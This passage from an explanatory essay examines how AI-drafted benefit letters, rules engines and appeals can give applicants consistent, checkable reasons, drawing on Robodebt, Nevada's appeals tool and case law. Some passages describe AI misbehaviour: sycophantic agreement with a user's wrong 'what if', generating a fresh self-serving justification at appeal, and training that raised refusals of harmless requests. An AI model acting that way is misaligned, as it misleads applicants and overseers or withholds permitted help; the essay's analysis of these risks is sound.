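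4. A language model turns this record into a letter: "We will end your CalFresh benefits on 31 July because your income is over the limit. We counted $2,678.41 a month: $728.11 from your job and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. Your limit is $2,082."

The county explained that "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". At the hearing, the man accepted the amounts but said he had been told that his unemployment benefits wouldn't count. A letter with a breakdown of his income would have shown him that they counted.

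The record also has to specify which limit the letter cites, because two caseworkers with the same file could easily have given the man different figures. The county's calculation in the hearing decision lists $1,354 as the maximum, while Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used $2,082. If he otherwise qualified for the higher limit, he was over it by $596.41, not $1,324.41.

### Rejecting a letter that adds or drops a ground

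The language model can still get the letter wrong, so software should extract the grounds from each draft and compare them with the record. For Ruth, the engine would record two codes, INCOME and SAVINGS.

| Draft letter to Ruth | Grounds in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income of $2,150 is over the $2,000 limit, and your savings of $3,600 are over the $3,000 limit." | INCOME, SAVINGS | Send |
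| "Your income of $2,150 is over the $2,000 limit." | INCOME | Reject: SAVINGS is missing |
| "Your income and savings are over the limits, and we have no proof of your address." | INCOME, SAVINGS, ADDRESS | Reject: ADDRESS is not in the record |
| "Your income of $2,510 is over the $2,000 limit, and your savings of $3,600 are over the $3,000 limit." | INCOME, SAVINGS | Reject: the income figure is wrong |

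Ordinary software can compare the figures, but recognising the grounds in free text usually takes a second language model, which should not be given the record. If 4% of drafts are faulty and the second model misses 5% of those, about 2 faulty drafts in every 1,000 drafts would go undetected (0.04 × 0.05), or more if both models tend to misread the same sentences. After two rejections, the system can send a fixed template instead.

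An agency could also use templates for everyone, with one approved paragraph per reason code. Staff would have to write and check 200 paragraphs to cover 20 codes in 10 languages, and software could assemble these into letters for more than a million combinations of grounds. Prompt instructions did little to even out style in Veldanda's tests, so templates are also the safer way to make letters equally readable. Templates are probably enough for a benefit with fixed limits. A language model is more useful when the agency has to answer something the applicant raised, such as Ruth's point that some of the money belongs to her mother.

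A template must still leave room for specific facts and the rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025) reproduces a case in which Los Angeles County asked a judge to dismiss an appeal as late. The judge refused because the county's notice did not give a specific enough reason or cite the law.

### Checking a letter against the law

Comparing a letter with a record works only if the agency has a reliable record. Sunny, in a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, compared CalFresh explanations with the law instead. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. The system matched the claims in each explanation to the vocabulary of these rules, so that "You must live in the county you file in" and "Address on file belongs to another county" became the same statement. Finally, a program called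 a solver checked whether the claims, the facts and the rules could all be true together.

Sunny tested the system on 43 appeals. In 42, the solver's result matched the judge's ruling on whether the county's reasoning was lawful. The system was worse at identifying the exact provision that a faulty explanation violated, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, partly because it often picked a neighbouring clause.

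Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla later ran 50 cases twice, once with the real decision and once with it reversed, and the solver was correct about 98% of the time. This was an easy test, because a letter about excess income can't justify an approval.

The system would also pass a letter that told Ruth only about her income, because it looks up only the rules a letter mentions, and excess income is a lawful ground for refusing her. So it can catch a reason that doesn't support the decision, but can't detect that one is missing. Sunny adds that the system doesn't check whether explanations are true, so it would pass a lawful reason even if something else had driven the decision.

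### Writing the rules as code

A rules engine gives everyone the same reasons even if its programmers have misread the law. New Zealand began translating legislation into software in 2018, an approach now known as rules as code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most such projects worldwide are still pilots and concentrate on areas such as benefit eligibility and tax. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how encoding France's family benefit rules in Catala, a programming language for legislation, helped reveal a bug in the official software.

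Language models can speed up the translation of rules into code if they have the right documents. In experiments Digital Government Hub published in 2025, GPT-4o filled in a standard form with the SNAP rules of Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got every income and asset limit wrong from memory, but nearly everything right when it could search the states' policy documents. Writing a whole program was harder, and its best code for a single Georgia rule about registering for work was only partly correct.

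Sunny found that instructions mattered just as much. The model o1 produced acceptable rules in 7% of attempts with a minimal prompt and in 93% with a strict template. But one of the reference rules in the thesis is wrong. Read literally, it makes everyone within the income limit eligible, whatever their savings.

Researchers who grade code against their own reading of the law can easily miss errors in that reading. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) instead checked an encoding of the law against 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they were small or medium enterprises. The encoding matched 83–86% of the statements, and 89–90% once it included a transitional provision that let some firms keep their old status until March 2018. This provision isn't in the main text of the law, and a program that omitted it would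 give every affected firm the same wrong reason.

The law is also unclear about what happened to those firms after March 2018. The two readings gave different results for 189 of the yearly statements, and 130 of these fitted the reading Bae preferred. If two agencies encoded different readings, each agency's decisions would be uniform, but the two would give identical firms different answers.

Some rules can't be encoded at all. Bae gives the example of Germany, where hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures, and insurers may challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions.

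### When a language model has to decide

Rules against harassment need judgement too, so a platform may let a language model decide whether a post breaks them. It can require the model to choose its grounds from a fixed list and quote the words that support each one. Software can then reject any ground that isn't on the list and any quotation that isn't in the post. But the model may still choose a different ground or quote different evidence next time, as some models did in Suzuki's tests.

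The platform can reduce this variation by running the model several times and using the ground it cites most often. Suppose that for a certain post, the model cites harassment in 90% of runs and privacy in 10%. If the model runs once for each user, two users who posted it would get the same ground 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With a majority vote over nine runs for each user, they would get the same ground 99.8% of the time. But if the split is 60 to 40, voting raises agreement only from 52% to 61%. A person should decide such close cases, and the platform can then apply that decision to later posts of the same kind.

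A model can also be wrong every time it is given the same case. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 7 of 68 cases under fictional rules for certifying spacecraft. The researchers ran each of those seven cases ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 runs. A prompt designed to fix the problem reduced the wrongful rejections to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

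A month later, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that offers a rules engine, and the engine's perfect score in these tests shows only that it followed their own encoding of the rules. Still, the 70 identical errors are a good reason not to treat agreement between runs as proof that an answer is right.

### Storing the reasons

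Whichever system makes the decision, the organisation can generate the reasons once, store them and use them for every later letter, phone call and appeal. A model update then can't change the reasons an applicant gets for an old decision. But if the model cited income for one applicant and savings for another in the same circumstances, storing the reasons preserves that difference.

To keep its reasons uniform, the system has to search for an earlier case with the same relevant facts before it generates new ones. Matching is easy for a fact such as "over both limits" but difficult for a post whose meaning depends on context. A mistake in the first case will spread to every case that matches it, though the agency can later find and correct all of those cases together.

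### Training a model to match its explanations

Pres and colleagues change the model itself. Their method, Self-CTRL, works like this:

1. In one session, the model describes how it handles a type of request.
2. In another session, it answers a request of that type without seeing the description.
3. A program or a panel of AI judges scores how well the description fits the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, changes the descriptions, the answers or both.

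The researchers first tried this on imaginary coins, where a correct explanation is just a number. The model learned to produce heads at a different rate for each of 100 named coins and then had to state the rates. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely the stated rates matched the model's own coin flips. On coins left out of the Self-CTRL training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

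Another AI model read Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the descriptions were accurate. Training the explanations raised the share of these requests that Llama refused from 36% to 92%, as described earlier. Training the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

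Without safeguards, the models often drifted towards descriptions such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour. A benefits letter that said "we applied the eligibility criteria" would be similarly vague. Pres and colleagues prevented such descriptions with structured questions and extra rewards. The training data also has to include cases on both sides of a rule. For example, another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that the training could not teach it to describe when it refuses.

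Self-CTRL has not been tested on benefit decisions, and it doesn't guarantee that any one letter is true or that two letters match. An agency would also have to be careful about whether to train the model's decisions or its explanations, because changing decisions to fit the explanations would be wrong if those explanations misstated the law.

### What uniform reasons can hide

Closed lists and templates work poorly for unusual cases. Suppose a court has frozen Omar's account, so he can't spend his $3,600. If the only available code is SAVINGS, his letter won't explain whether the freeze matters. The agency can add an "other" code that requires a caseworker to write out the reason and cite the rule. It should review these cases regularly and create new codes for common reasons, or use of the "other" code will keep growing.

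Uniform text can also hide an unstable decision. If a model would refuse the same person in six runs out of ten, a template makes the refusal look as certain as one based on a fixed limit. The organisation therefore has to compare the decisions and grounds from repeated runs before it produces the letter.

Removing contradictions from an AI's explanations may also remove a useful warning that its answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions and answers from a fictional AI system. When the system gave a wrong answer with a consistent explanation, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time. When the explanation contradicted itself, agreement fell to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. One such explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live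 in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers did not create the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. Each contradiction was also within one text, whereas Ruth can see a contradiction between her letter and Omar's only if they compare them. Making the letters match therefore removes a warning that most people never get. The organisation can preserve the warning by telling applicants when repeated runs disagreed.

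Showing the evidence may also help. When the system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links to sources reduced agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. A benefits letter could name the bank statement the savings figure came from.

### Follow-up questions in a chat

Even if a letter gives every recipient the same reasons, a chatbot can give different ones when a recipient asks about it. Omar might ask, "So if I spend $700 of my savings, I'll get the benefit?" A model that tends to agree with users could easily say yes.

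A model can't safely rely on its general knowledge of the programme to answer questions. Claude Fable 5, the best general-purpose model in Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, answered 71.7% of questions about SNAP correctly in June 2026. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated, so newer models may do better. A model can still make mistakes when given an official document. In one of the Digital Government Hub experiments, GPT-4o had Georgia's policy document but wrongly listed being aged 53 to 59 as a condition for getting SNAP.

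The chatbot should instead take its answers from the stored record and send "what if" questions to the rules engine. For Omar, the engine would test savings of $2,900 with an income of $2,150 and return a refusal with the code INCOME. The chatbot could then reply, "No. Your savings would be within the limit, but your income would still be $150 too high." The software that checks letters can also compare this reply with the engine's result. If a question goes beyond the record and the rules, the chatbot should pass it to an official.

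Many people will never ask a follow-up question, especially if they have already been given an explanation. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when the AI system's answer was correct and had no sources, 71.4% of participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 28.2% if it came with one. A letter that gives Omar only one of his two grounds may therefore satisfy him enough that he never opens the chat.

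## What does an appeals process need?

Suppose Ruth appeals and proves that the agency should have ignored her $200 of one-off overtime. At the hearing, the agency replies that her savings are too high anyway. She hasn't brought her bank statements. An appeals process has to stop the agency from changing its reason like this. It also needs a reviewer who can disagree with the AI system, and a way to help people with the same problem who didn't appeal.

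### Fixing the reasons when the decision is made

US courts limit this kind of substitution. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that stopped managers from profiting on shares they bought during their company's reorganisation. The SEC had based the order on principles of fairness that courts had developed, but the Court found that those principles didn't support it. The Court held that it had to judge the order on the grounds the SEC had used, even though the SEC might have found others.

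The U.S. Supreme Court added that it was not requiring agencies to explain themselves in any particular way. An agency can therefore improve the wording of its reasons later, as long as the grounds stay the same.

*Chenery* doesn't guarantee a different outcome. The SEC reconsidered the case and, in the U.S. Supreme Court's words, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Court upheld the new order in 1947, so the managers lost after four more years. But they had been able to challenge the new reasons, which they could not have done if the Court had supplied them itself.

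The rule is stricter than the one for other public bodies. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that courts regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's decision even if that court gave the wrong reasons.

English courts reach a similar result by refusing to hear late explanations. Andrei Ermakov moved from Greece to London and applied to Westminster City Council for housing. The council wrote to Greece to corroborate his account, got no reply, and refused his application on the ground that he was intentionally homeless. An officer later swore that the real reason was that Ermakov had accommodation available in Greece (*Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*). In 1995 the Court of Appeal refused to admit this evidence and quashed the decision, according to vLex's *R v Westminster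 City Council, ex parte Ermakov*.

Courts can still admit later evidence to "elucidate or, exceptionally, correct or add to" the reasons, a test quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons*. A later judgment reproduced by 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, gives transcription errors and accidentally omitted words as examples. So the agency could correct "$2,510" to "$2,150" in Ruth's letter, but not replace "income" with "savings".

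An explanation can come too late to be relied on, even if it is true. In *Lanner Parish Council v The Cornwall Council* (2013), a planning committee had approved 25 houses under a policy that allowed about 12, and its official reasons got the policy wrong. The council produced evidence that the members had known the correct policy when they voted. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held that he should not have relied on evidence that contradicted the official record.

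These rules apply when a court reviews a decision. In many benefit appeals, a hearing officer decides the case afresh and may consider grounds that weren't in the letter, so the appeals process needs its own rule. If the agency wants to rely on Ruth's savings, it should send her a new notice and give her time to answer it. Listing both grounds in the first letter would make the second notice unnecessary.

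### Asking the model again

Westminster's officer could try to remember why he had refused Ermakov. A new session of a language model has no access to an earlier one, apart from any text that someone saved and supplies. If the agency asks the model at the appeal why it refused Ruth, the model will generate a new justification from the file.

In the earlier example, the model gave income as the reason in 55% of sessions and savings in 40%, so a second session would give the same reason as the first only about 46% of the time (0.55² + 0.40²). The prompt will usually have changed too. It may now include the outcome and Ruth's evidence about her overtime, and a model told to defend the refusal can easily give the one reason she has not rebutted.

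An agency could also run the model repeatedly and submit the most convincing answer. If each session has a 40% chance of citing savings, the chance that at least one of ten sessions will is 99.4% (1 − 0.6¹⁰). The hearing officer would see one confident explanation and never learn about the other nine. The agency should therefore submit the record it saved on the day of the decision and label anything the model wrote later as a new argument.

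### What the person needs, and how much time

Ruth needs the facts the agency relied on and where each came from, such as "savings of $3,600, from your bank statement of 1 March". She also needs the rule as it stood on that date. With these she can check whether the figure is right and whether the rule covers her.

The record should also name the version of the system. Ruth probably can't use this herself, but an adviser with 40 clients might notice that all those who were refused since the May update have the same mistake in their letters.

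People have 90 days to request a SNAP hearing, but may have only ten if they want to keep their benefits in the meantime. Someone who can't pay rent without the benefit effectively has ten days, so the evidence has to come with the decision letter. If Ruth must request her file and wait three weeks for it, it will arrive after the ten days have passed, and the longer deadline will be of little help to her.

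### How few people appeal

Even a good appeals process helps only the people who use it. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

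That means appeals corrected about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to the unchallenged denials. But if only one in five of those would have been reversed, that would be about 725,000 denials, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected.

A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, a letter naming the missing document could have made the appeal unnecessary. The federal data don't record the reasons for denials, so nobody can tell from them how often this happened.

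The rates also differ greatly between insurers. CVS Health's members appealed 19.9% of denials and Kaiser's 1.6%, while the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and far fewer services need approval, 6.4% of denials led to an appeal in 2022 and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. A high success rate may mean that an insurer denies too much at first or that it reviews appeals generously, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

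### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Most experiments have measured how people feel about a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

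In a small study of a nutrition app, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019), explanations that contained no real information led to about as much trust as genuine ones. A benefits agency could likewise get good survey results with letters that make people feel informed without helping them.

Offering an appeal doesn't always improve people's opinion of a decision. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of appealing against automated content moderation. None made participants rate the decision as fairer, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decisions in their own cases and to the inconsistency of the whole system, which an individual appeal could not fix.

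None of these studies shows whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. Researchers could test this by giving people a mixture of correct and incorrect refusals and counting which ones they contest. Suppose there are 100 of each, and people contest 30 of each when the letter is vague, but 10 correct and 40 incorrect refusals when it is specific. With the specific letter, people contest ten more of the incorrect refusals but file 50 appeals instead of 60, which would also save the agency work. If the specific letter merely made people feel well treated, they might contest fewer refusals of both kinds, and a satisfaction survey would count this as a success even though more mistakes went uncontested.

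### Nevada's appeals tool

Agencies are also starting to use AI in the appeals themselves. In 2024, Nevada's employment agency had more than 10,000 unemployment appeals outstanding (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). It had been working with Google since September 2023 on the tool that Pasquale discusses (Route Fifty, *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). The tool searches a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals (Gizmodo, *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*) and drafts a ruling for the referee who conducted the hearing.

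In *Transforming Public Service*, its 2025 entry for a technology award, the agency said that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency, but it gave no figures for consistency. In March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). The award entry is therefore unlikely to describe results from live appeals.

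During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected. The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, the tool would write 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals, and the referees would have to catch them.

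The 90% standard applies to decisions, so a draft could pass with the right outcome and the wrong reason. The test may also be too easy, because the tool could copy the original ruling if the old appeals used for testing are in the database it searches.

The agency expects the tool to take five minutes per case and the referee's check another 10 to 30, or 15 to 35 minutes in total. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The tool could save a lot of time on complicated cases, but it could add time to the simplest ones unless referees stop checking carefully. Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's (*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024)).

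Nevada's referees hear the witnesses themselves, which is a real protection against rubber-stamping. The agency could strengthen it by having them write down a provisional outcome and the main reason before they open the draft. That would take a minute or two, and a referee who had written "quit because of unsafe work" would be more likely to notice that the draft never mentions safety. Reviewers who did not attend the hearing should read the evidence before any AI summary, because they can't tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out a document.

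Referees also need permission to disagree with the draft. If they have to write a page to depart from it but only have to click to accept it, they will usually accept it. The right to human intervention in EU and UK data protection law then gives people little protection. A second AI review is no substitute for a human one, especially if it uses the same model, which can repeat the same error in every run.

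### How consistent are human judges?

A fair test of AI compares it with the people who would otherwise decide, and those people can differ greatly from one another. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. At those rates, the two would have disagreed on at least 83 of the same 100 cases.

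The judges didn't hear the same cases, so differences among applicants could explain part of the gap. GAO's 2017 review of disability hearings adjusted for such differences and estimated that the chance of winning benefits could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

By that standard, a model that changed its decision in 10% of repeated runs would be an improvement. The comparison is reasonable from an applicant's point of view, because which session or judge they get is a matter of luck. But asylum and disability cases depend on credibility and medical judgement. Human caseworkers applying a $3,000 savings limit probably disagree much less, so an agency should measure how often its own staff disagree on its own cases before it calls a model more consistent.

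These figures also cover only outcomes. Two judges may refuse an applicant for different reasons, and neither study shows how often that happens.

A harsh judge affects only the people who appear before that judge, and comparing the judge with others can reveal the problem. When a single system decides every case, a mistake affects everyone, and comparing their letters doesn't reveal it because the letters all agree.

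### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had this defect. From 2015 it used software, based on simple arithmetic rather than AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the pay the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

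Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their annual pay of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would record $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone who couldn't disprove this got a bill. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips more than five years old.

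The responsible department had found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those its staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lawyers at another department had also advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful.

Many people appealed successfully. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A government lawyer found no error of law in the ruling, and the department did not appeal.

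It did not change the scheme either. Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In total, the tribunal rejected debts because of averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. (The responsible minister gave Parliament a figure of 424 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) The 114 decisions that accepted averaging did not address the legal provisions that made it doubtful. Averaging continued until November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

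The appeals failed to stop it for several reasons:

- The tribunal heard first-level appeals in private and did not publish the rulings. The department didn't tell other tribunal members about them, so each appellant had to make the argument from the beginning.
- An appeal by the department would have led to a public hearing. A government lawyer noted in 2018 that this would expose the question of legality.
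- Nobody senior had to read the rulings. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key one (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).
- When two people went to the Federal Court in 2019, the government took steps to avoid a judgment on averaging. It recalculated one woman's debt within days of her claim.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. The tribunal's 545 rulings amount to about one for every 800 of those people. The Royal Commission concluded that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on such a systemic failure.

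The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could look beyond single cases, but reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman's investigation. A body that compares cases therefore needs to take records directly from the system instead of relying on the agency's account of them.

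The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended publishing first-level rulings that reach important legal conclusions, alerting senior officials to them, and considering whether to create a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. But none of the recommendations requires an agency to reopen similar cases when it loses an appeal.

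### Reopening similar cases

The argument for requiring an agency to correct the same error in other cases is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose Ruth's appeal shows that the agency's software always wrongly counts one-off overtime as income. The reason she wins applies to everyone whose one-off overtime it counted. If the agency corrects only her case, it treats her differently from people in the same position simply because she appealed, and appealing has nothing to do with who qualifies for the benefit.

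Agencies can object that deadlines exist to make decisions final. This is a good argument when reopening a case means arguing again about old facts, but it is much weaker when the agency already has the facts and knows that its software misapplied the rule. People given a false reason may also have missed the deadline because they believed it.

How far the agency has to search depends on the error.

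| What Ruth's appeal reveals | Who else may be affected | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| The software counts one-off overtime as income | Everyone with overtime on file | Find and correct all of these cases |
| A language model misread her bank statement | Unknown | Recheck a random sample of decisions by the same version |
| An official typed her pay incorrectly | Probably nobody | Correct her case |

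The middle row is common with language models, because the same model may misread one statement and read the next correctly. Suppose this version has handled 50,000 applications. If the agency rechecks 300 at random and finds no similar error, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are affected. That could still be almost 500 people, so the agency may want a larger sample if the error cost applicants their rent money. If it finds several errors, it should look for what those files have in common and search for other files that share it.

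A tribunal's ruling may be wrong, as the split over averaging shows. An agency that disagrees with a ruling should appeal and put similar cases on hold until the appeal is decided. An agency that does neither, as in Robodebt, can keep collecting money under a method it won't defend in public.

The agency should also be more cautious about reopening cases when the error favoured the recipients. It can apply the correct rule from then on, but demanding back money people spent in good faith could do more harm than the original mistake.

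Australia's government eventually reopened the cases, cancelled all the debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and repaid what it had collected. It could do this because its records showed which debts were based on averaging. If an agency records only "financial criteria" as the ground for every refusal, it can't find the people it needs to contact.

### Cost and delay

Delay hurts appellants too, and safeguards can add to it. In a randomised study of unemployment appeals in Massachusetts, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) found that offering claimants free help from law students made their cases take longer but had no statistically significant effect on whether they won. Many claimants in the comparison group found help elsewhere, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

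Most of the safeguards here need little time. Once someone has built the record-keeping, the reasons, facts and system version are saved automatically. Searching for similar cases is quick if the grounds come from a fixed list, though correcting those cases may not be.

Careful human review is the main running cost, but it is a modest one. If Nevada's referees spent the full 30 minutes checking each draft in a backlog of 10,000 appeals, the work would take 5,000 hours, or slightly less than three people working for a year. For comparison, the AI project has a budget of $2.6 million. Cutting the check to ten minutes would save the work of about two people, but it would reduce scrutiny at the stage where a mistake is hardest to correct.

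An agency that can't review every case thoroughly should spend less time on cases where the rule is a fixed limit and nobody disputes the figures, and more on disputed facts, matters of judgement, and cases where repeated runs of the model give different results. If it keeps paying existing recipients until the hearing, as *Goldberg* requires for welfare, the agency bears the cost of delay. It then has a reason to decide quickly, and the recipient can wait for a careful answer.
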